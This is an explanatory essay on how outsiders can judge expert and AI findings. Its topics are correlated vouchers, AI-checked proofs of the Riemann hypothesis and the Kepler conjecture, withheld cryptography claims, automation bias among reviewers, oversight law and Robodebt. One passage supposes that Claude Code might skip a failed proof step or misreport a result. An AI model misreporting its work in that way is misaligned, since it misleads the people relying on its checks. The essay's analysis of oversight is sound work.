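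Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks whether a field has any test whose results outsiders can judge. A mechanic's customers can tell whether the car starts. Passengers cannot follow aeronautical engineering, but they know that planes rarely crash. Other fields have no such test. Nguyen's examples include number theory, where he says he couldn't tell a good proof from "mechanically generated garbage". Outsiders can sometimes judge such a field by a neighbouring one. They can trust particle physicists, for example, because nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and build reactors that work.

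Nguyen calls a field with neither a test nor such a link a *cognitive island*, and thinks morality and the arts are likely examples. A complete novice there has no way to find an expert. People with some knowledge can look for advisers whose judgement matches their own, but those with bad judgement will then choose bad advisers, who make their judgement worse. This can happen even to honest, careful people. Nguyen says people can recognise someone with better judgement than their own by noticing whose arguments keep changing their minds on reflection. This method is less reassuring if the adviser is an AI model trained on people's approval.

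Proof checkers have given outsiders something close to a test for proofs in number theory, which the field used to lack. Outsiders still can't recognise a good proof, but they can find out whether several checkers accepted it, and people can test those checkers on false proofs. Outsiders can similarly use track records to judge opaque predictions, but not long-range forecasts or claims about fairness.

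Some philosophers doubt that novices should try to choose between rival experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that trying will not reliably lead them from doubt to a better-justified judgement. This objection is strong when competent experts with similar records disagree, but weaker when there is a test that does not depend on either expert's word.

### When several vouchers count as one

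Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three people endorse it. Each of them endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If their errors are independent, the three endorsements multiply the odds by 64, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to about 98%. If all three took their answer from one tool that is as accurate as each of them, the odds are multiplied by 4 only once, and the probability rises to 80%.

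Goldman derived the general rule. Once a first expert has vouched for a claim, the ratio for a second is:

P(second vouches | first vouches, claim true) ÷ P(second vouches | first vouches, claim false)

A second expert's agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. If an independent expert would agree 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A guru's blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and the follower adds no evidence. Someone who copies the guru only 40% of the time also adds none if they are equally likely to do so when the guru is wrong. To add evidence, the second expert must have some chance of catching the first one's mistakes, either by gathering separate evidence or by testing the first expert's reasons.

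Outsiders often don't know whether vouchers shared a tool. The table shows how far belief rises when everyone vouches for the claim:

| Number of vouchers | All independent | 10% chance that all used one tool | All used one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90% | 80% |

In the middle column, ten vouchers are less convincing than three. Ten independent vouchers would all pass a true claim only about 11% of the time, so when all ten do, the chance that they used the same tool rises from 10% to about 51%. A unanimous panel may therefore be a reason to ask how its members reached their verdicts.

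Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind Goldman's rule is not always true. It could fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If three people who are good at judging mathematicians all rely on the same mathematician, their choice is evidence that she is reliable, even if none of them has checked her proof. Experts' choice of an AI tool could likewise be evidence that it is reliable, but only if they chose it for its accuracy and not because everyone else uses it.

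### Claude Code and the Riemann proof

Andrew Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein each used Claude Code to check the Riemann proof. Claude Code is a programming tool from Anthropic, whose model helped find the proof. If the tool tended to skip a failed step or misreport a result, it might do so for both men, and the second report would add little to the first. An outsider who counted them as two independent experts would be too confident in the proof.

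The worry is limited because other programs, not Claude Code, decided whether the proof was valid. Claude Code ran those programs, but they are deterministic, so they give the same verdict on the same file whoever runs them. Sutherland published the four commands that repeat the main check, so a sceptic can run them without any AI system. He also published a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents. Even a tiny change to a file would almost certainly change its hash, so people can confirm they are checking the same proof.

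Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log of the problems he ran into. He also lists other people's checks, including a separate rebuild by Elliot Arledge and a website where Bartosz Naskręcki records who has checked what. Rubinstein checked the shortened proof without the sandbox that protects against hostile code, because his university's computers did not allow it. Sutherland's runs used the sandbox and gave the same result.

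Repeating a check guards against false reports and faulty computers, but a thousand runs of nanoda would all share any bug in nanoda. Using other kernels protects against that. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, but other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean before the Riemann proof existed.

People without a large computer still have to rely on other people's word, but they can also treat the absence of complaints as evidence. Nguyen cites the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's point that we know no meteor hit a major city yesterday because we would have heard about it. The same reasoning applies to the Riemann proof, because many people can run the kernels, and anyone whose kernel rejected the proof would have become famous for reporting it.

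### The referees of the Kepler proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed a panel of twelve referees. After four years the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

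The panel's 99% is hard for an outsider to interpret because it was an impression and not a measured success rate. No one has a record of how often referees are right about proofs of this kind. The twelve referees' judgments were also not independent, because they worked from the same manuscript and faced the same obstacle. The other kinds of evidence Goldman describes were excellent, since the referees had strong credentials and no obvious reason to favour Hales. But this could not make up for the part of the proof they were unable to check.

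The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started formalising it, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. During that work they reorganised the argument and published a list of errors in the original, none of which overturned the result. Once the formal proof was finished, experts had to vouch only for the formal statement and the proof assistants instead of thousands of calculations. This was a much smaller task, and other people could repeat it.

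### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

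Outsiders therefore have no arguments to examine. They have the agreement of two companies and two governments, but all of it may originate with the companies. The US government heard of the weaknesses from them, and Whitehouse said that his agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The British confirmation adds evidence to the extent that British cryptographers tested the mathematics themselves. The word "valid" suggests that they did, but the public cannot tell how thoroughly. The companies' separate discoveries would support each other more strongly if both had found the same weakness, but their statement does not specify whether they did.

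Both companies gain from a reputation for powerful models, so they have an interest in such announcements. But they are also moving their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. That effort is good evidence that they believe the weaknesses are real, though weaker evidence that they are right about how serious the problem is.

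Anthropic also has a record that outsiders can check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results (2026)*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anybody can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack, so experts have to study the argument or check that a formal statement of it is right.

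The NSA's record on unexplained advice is mixed. In the 1970s IBM consulted the agency when it designed the DES cipher, and neither would explain how they had chosen some of its tables. Many people suspected a hidden weakness. In the 1990s the public learned that the tables protected DES against an attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered when DES was designed. But the NSA also promoted a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which became a US standard in 2006. A year later two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. The US standards agency dropped the generator in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done this.

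Another announcement that week shows how much publication helps. Rumours had circulated for two weeks that an AI model had broken widely used encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that by the next day outside cryptographers had concluded there was no immediate threat. The new attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

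Outsiders cannot make such a judgement about the withheld weaknesses, and the official accounts of how serious they are do not obviously agree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA called them a significant threat in its own notice, while the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in their joint statement. Both could be true of a serious flaw that nobody can exploit yet. The lack of objections from independent cryptographers does not help, because they have nothing to test.

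The companies could offer more evidence without publishing their methods. If they have a practical attack on digital signatures, outsiders could choose a message and ask them to forge a signature on it. This would reveal which algorithm is weak but not how to break it. They couldn't demonstrate an attack this way if it needs more computing power than anyone has, although a zero-knowledge proof might work in principle. The companies could also publish a hash of their full report now, so that they can't quietly change it before releasing it.

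How much confirmation people need depends on what they plan to do. Many organisations already intended to adopt the newer standards because future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption. Moderate trust in the agencies is enough to justify adopting them sooner, but shutting down an essential service would require much better evidence.

### Keeping experts when machines do the work

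In all these cases, somebody had to know enough to check a machine or to recognise that they could not. Koberda argues that society needs such people as a backup who can question and overrule machines' conclusions. He points out that anyone can now get a sophisticated but subtly wrong argument from an AI system, while finding the error may take years of training. He compares these people to airline pilots, who still learn to fly although an autopilot handles much of the flight.

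Studies of other professions suggest that unused skills fade, though unevenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

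Beginners may be at greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

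Machines can also make experts better. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed millions of moves made by professional Go players since 1950 and found that the players' decisions improved noticeably after AI programs surpassed humans. But these players study with the programs and then compete without them, so they get constant practice thinking for themselves. A mathematician or radiologist whose employer wants quick results may not get that practice.

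An optimist could reply that expertise can shift to new tasks. Few engineers today could compute a table of logarithms by hand, and this hasn't made bridges worse. After the Kepler proof, experts moved from checking calculations to checking formal statements and software. Specialists in AI findings could similarly become auditors who examine definitions, test sets and checking programs, and leave the rest to machines.

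This is already happening, but auditing still takes knowledge of the subject. Two number theorists noticed that Mathlib's first definition of the Riemann hypothesis overlooked the point s = 1. More generally, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases and takes away the routine work that used to teach them how to handle those cases. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests the same problem, since an auditor's job is to find errors.

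Koberda therefore proposes that doctoral students do some of their training without AI and some with it. He also wants the thesis and its defence to show that the student has understood the work, since a finished proof no longer shows this. Training without AI would help keep auditors independent as well as skilled. An auditor who settles every doubt about Claude's work by asking Claude is like the guru's follower, and their approval adds almost nothing to what Claude has already said.

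## When a human reviewer's approval adds information

Laws and company policies often require a person to approve what a machine recommends before anyone acts on it. The approval is evidence that the recommendation is right only if the person would have rejected at least some wrong ones.

Suppose a system recommends granting or refusing 1,000 loans and is right in 950 cases. Two reviewers each approve 98% of its correct recommendations. The lenient reviewer also approves 90% of the wrong ones, while the careful one approves only 30%.

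| | Lenient reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations approved, out of 950 | 931 | 931 |
| Wrong recommendations approved, out of 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.09 | 3.3 |
| Share of approved recommendations that are right | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Total rejections | 24 | 54 |

Without any review, 95% of the recommendations are right, and the lenient reviewer's approval raises that figure by less than half a percentage point. A manager who looked only at approval rates would hardly notice the difference between the two reviewers, because the lenient one approves 97.6% of all recommendations and the careful one 94.6%. A low rejection rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers aren't really checking.

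### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The employer needs cases whose answers it knows to tell the two reviewers apart. It can mix wrong recommendations into the ordinary workload, count how many each reviewer approves, and remove them before anyone acts on them. It also has to include recommendations it knows to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

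A handful of planted errors is not enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate reliably. A reviewer who catches 7 out of 10 could have a true catch rate between about 35% and 93%. Catching 70 out of 100 narrows the range to 60–79%.

Airports already test screeners this way. Software in many X-ray machines inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. But such a test measures only whether screeners catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. According to results leaked in 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

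People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. An employer who plants errors in a tenth of cases for a week may therefore measure alertness that disappears once the planting stops. Planting errors permanently is better, since it also keeps them common enough for reviewers to expect them. This matters more as AI systems improve and their real errors become rarer.

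Testing reviewers with planted false claims is hardest for findings that nobody can follow, because somebody has to know that the planted claim is false. Testers can add an error to a sound argument or reuse claims that later turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who catches these may still miss the subtler mistakes of a more capable system.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine fails to flag.

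Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong AI suggestions affect reviewers' accuracy. They had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the design. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 30% is probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the study shows how strong the effect can be but not how often it does harm.

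Training does not remove the bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice.

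*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial published in November in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Real systems seldom fail so abruptly, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but the trial still gives reason not to rely on users to report that a system has stopped working.

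One popular remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. This reduced over-reliance in some earlier experiments, but it did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last stage, the physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the machine's answer first.

A different remedy worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which repeated the Pakistani design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Again, half the recommendations contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The physicians may have become more critical, but the other models did part of the checking,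 and they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

Not every study finds that people give in easily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They switched to the AI system's side of that threshold only 67 times. In 38 of these cases they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But that rate is calculated over all 560 estimates, including the many in which the system was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate at which experts yielded to wrong advice that contradicted them must have been higher.

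The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. A company that lets staff approve with one click but makes them write a paragraph to object can expect more approvals, whatever the quality of the recommendations.

### When the machine is better than the reviewer

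The lenient reviewer of loans adds little information and can also lower accuracy. If rejecting a recommendation means doing the opposite, this reviewer corrects 5 wrong decisions but reverses 19 correct ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.6%. The careful reviewer also reverses 19 correct decisions but corrects 35 wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 96.6%.

Now suppose the bank buys a system that is right 99% of the time. The careful reviewer, working as before, corrects 7 of its 10 mistakes but spoils about 20 correct decisions, so accuracy drops to 97.7%. Even catching all 10 mistakes would not make up for the 20 spoiled decisions. The careful reviewer's approval is still informative, since 99.7% of the approved recommendations are right. But about three quarters of the rejections are wrong, so the bank should check a rejected recommendation again before making the final decision.

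Experiments show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better, and 0.46 better than people alone on tasks where people were better.

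In one team's results, adding human judgment made an AI system less accurate at one task and more accurate at another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while those who are worse than the AI system are also bad at noticing when it is wrong.

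Two years later, the same researchers looked at generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the first review. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI system alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Still, a nearly new set of studies gave a strikingly similar result.

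Doctors can lose the benefit of a more accurate AI system by ignoring it, as well as by trusting it at the wrong times. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who could not. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system identified every case of a serious narrowing of a heart valve. Cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6% of the cases, and most cardiologists, especially the most experienced, changed their reports little when they had the system's help.

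A reviewer can improve on a stronger system only in the cases where the system is wrong and the reviewer is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these cases are by giving questions on knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer among the human raters was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to believe could have reached nearly 78%. The paper's best method, which used the human answer when the model was unsure, reached 69.3%, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong.

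Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions on which the model's suggestions were right, and accuracy did not improve significantly where they were wrong. The participants were ordinary internet users, so experts might have caught more errors. But GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a better model makes fewer errors for reviewers to catch.

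Human review is more likely to help when the reviewer has information the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of possible child neglect, and staff decide which to investigate. When a fault made the program display some wrong scores, staff overrode many of them. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge a case without knowing how the program worked. Dividing the work between people and AI may help in a similar way. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when each handled different parts of a task, but the comparison was exploratory and cannot establish the cause.

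### Why explanations can hide errors

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps reviewers to have the system explain each recommendation. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to the results, whereas *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

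These findings can all be true. Suppose the bank's reviewers approve 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones without explanations, and 98% and 90% with persuasive explanations. For the system that is right 95% of the time, the explanations raise the number of correct final decisions from 875 to 936 in 1,000, because the reviewers reject fewer correct recommendations. The explanations would therefore look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. But the reviewers now catch only 5 errors instead of 20, and the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 1.5 to 1.09.

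When a model makes a mistake, its explanation is usually based on the same mistake. If it misreads a scan, it can describe features that would support its diagnosis, and a doctor who trusts its reading will find the description sensible. The experiments in which people judged debates between AI systems showed that persuasion alone can shift people's verdicts toward the wrong answer.

Explanations do help when they make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer takes much less work than finding it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in 2023. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but anybody can trace a highlighted route and check whether it reaches the exit. The equivalent for a legal or medical recommendation is an exact quotation or a measurement that the reviewer can look up. There may be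 no equivalent for a prediction that depends on thousands of weak signals.

### What the law requires of reviewers

Many governments have nevertheless made human review their main safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that these policies assume people can reliably catch a program's mistakes, and that almost no evidence supports this. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty programs and blame junior staff for the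 errors.

Green wrote before chatbots became widespread, and the later trials mostly support his first point. He acknowledges the Allegheny staff as an exception. He proposes instead that agencies produce evidence that their form of review works before they use a program. Planted errors could supply that evidence.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Regulators have rejected the literal reading, under which the article would not apply if an employee signed each decision. Under British guidance, the rule still covers a decision that somebody has "rubberstamped".

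The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test is therefore how much the score determines the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision.

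In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a list of every step would be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must see it and decide how much to disclose.

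The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can do this even for an opaque model, by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model. The customer may learn that a longer employment record would have helped, and can correct the record if it is wrong. But such an explanation does not show that the score is good at predicting who will repay their debts.

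Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but pay little attention to whether they realistically can.

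Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the article to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, one reason for the delay is that the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

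*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that, under Colorado rules taking effect on 1 January 2027, the state will presume that an AI system's score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it beforehand. To rebut this presumption, an employer will need evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree. Such evidence can reveal that a recruiter approved scores without real scrutiny, but it cannot show that a conscientious recruiter would have recognised a bad score.

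### Robodebt

Review can fail even when the reasoning is easy to follow. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what each person had reported.

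A person who earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other six, has average earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Averaging makes this person appear to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, even though they reported everything correctly.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. An official who reviewed a case could confirm that the sum followed the department's method, but could not tell whether the debt was false without the fortnightly pay records. The official also had no power to abandon the method. This check passes true and false debts at the same rate, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

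Terry Carney, who had more authority as a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, did find the error. In March 2017 he ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department kept using the method and did not file an appeal, which would have led to a public hearing. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

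### Responsibility, appeal and the power to stop

Governments and companies also require approval for reasons other than catching errors, such as making somebody responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common condition for responsibility, which is that people can trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A radiologist who signs a result that no radiologist could evaluate does not meet that condition. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

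Responsibility can still rest with whoever chose to use the system. A hospital director may be unable to follow a model's reasoning but can answer for how the hospital tested the model, which patients it covers and what happens when it fails. This works only if the director accepts that responsibility in advance. Otherwise, after an accident, the blame may fall on whoever signed the individual decision, because that signature is the easiest to find.

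Appeals still partly work, because a person who challenges a decision often knows facts that the system lacked, and a reviewer can correct an income figure or a mistaken identity without understanding the model. The reviewer can do much less for someone who accepts the facts but disputes the prediction, and may only be able to offer a second opinion from a different system or a decision by a rule that people can follow. As Green points out, appeals also come after the harm and help only those with the time and knowledge to bring them. Carney's ruling helped the person who had appealed, while thousands of others kept receiving the same kind of bill.

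The power to stop a system depends least on understanding it. An official can suspend a program because its error rate has doubled, without knowing why. But somebody has to notice the increase, and the heart-sound trial suggests that users often will not. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians even struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI system's classification of their patients. It is safer to set a limit beforehand, such as a maximum number of confirmed errors per thousand cases, and to suspend the system automatically when it exceeds the limit. The organisation also needs another way to do the work, or nobody will dare to stop the system.

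When nobody can undo an action, such as deleting records or transferring money abroad, stopping the AI afterward is too late. Requiring approval first at least gives someone a chance to object. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, now ask for permission so often that many users stop reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If agents asked only before irreversible steps and showed exactly what would change, users would get fewer requests and could check what they were approving.

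## What happens to democratic accountability

An official who approves an AI system's recommendation usually acts for other people, and in a democracy those people can demand an account of the decision. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens says, the actor is only supplying information. Publishing documents is not enough either, because they might go unexamined. These relationships form a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to the voters, who can elect somebody else.

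Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials. A minister can have the virtue and sincerely want to explain everything even when the mechanism no longer works.

### A minister who cannot explain a policy

Suppose a health minister ends a programme of winter home visits to frail older people and spends the money on heart screening for people in their forties. The minister relies on an AI model with an excellent record of predicting hospital admissions and deaths. The model predicts that the change will improve the nation's health, but nobody can follow how it reached that prediction from millions of patient records.

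The minister still has to appear before parliament, but it is harder to say whose conduct parliament should examine. A company trained the model, analysts chose the records, an official worded the question, and the minister signed the order. Bovens discusses this "problem of many hands" and the usual political answer, in which the minister takes all the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. That works inside a ministry but less well for the engineers of a foreign company, whom the minister cannot discipline and parliament may have no power to summon.

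The duty to explain is weakened most. The minister can tell parliament what the model predicted, what the change cost and how accurate earlier forecasts were. Ordinarily, the minister would also explain why screening should do more good than home visits, for example because many people in their forties have high blood pressure without knowing it. But the minister doesn't know whether the model's forecast depends on that. The model will produce an explanation if asked, but the explanation may not reflect how it made the forecast.

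Members of parliament can still ask questions, and officials can answer some of them well. They know whom they consulted and how they tested the model. If a member asks about an unusually cold winter, officials can change the temperature and run the model again, which gives the committee a second number. But the committee can't examine the reasoning behind either number. If a human analyst had confused people who refuse visits with people who don't need them, a doctor on the committee might notice. If the model has made the same mistake, the doctor can't find it this way because there is no argument to check.

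Passing judgement involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" (the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*). Suppose 21,000 frail older people die the next winter, compared with an average of 20,000, and flu alone often moves the figure by 1,000 in either direction. Neither the critics nor the minister can show whether ending the visits killed anyone. Parliaments often get around this common political problem by asking whether the decision was sensible when the minister made it, but here they can ask only whether it was sensible to rely on the model.

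Parliament can still dismiss the minister, but the threat of dismissal improves decisions only if bad decisions lead to dismissal more often than good ones do. If members judge the minister by how the next winter happens to turn out, the minister has little reason to choose carefully. The threat may even lead ministers to follow the model despite their own doubts, since a mistake made on the advice of the best available system is easier to defend than one made by overruling it.

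Courts and tribunals are in a similar position. Terry Carney could rule against Australia's Robodebt scheme because he could follow its arithmetic and say what was wrong with it. A tribunal could find that the health minister had skipped a required consultation, but it would have no comparable way to find fault with the forecast.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts find the means

Most citizens could not follow the minister's reasoning even if a team of human experts had supplied it. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour that allows for this. Citizens choose their society's aims and how to balance them, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens remain in control provided that everyone else faithfully pursues those aims. On this view, citizens who want longer and healthier lives do not need to understand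 a health model.

In 2012 Christiano returned to the question of what could keep experts faithful. Part of his answer was that people's knowledge overlaps. An economist can explain much of a theory to a civil servant who has studied some economics, the civil servant can explain part of that to a minister, and so on to journalists and voters. Nobody in the chain understands everything, but each person knows enough of the previous person's subject to notice some mistakes. He also relied on competition, because political parties, unions and business groups have their own experts, who look for errors in each other's work.

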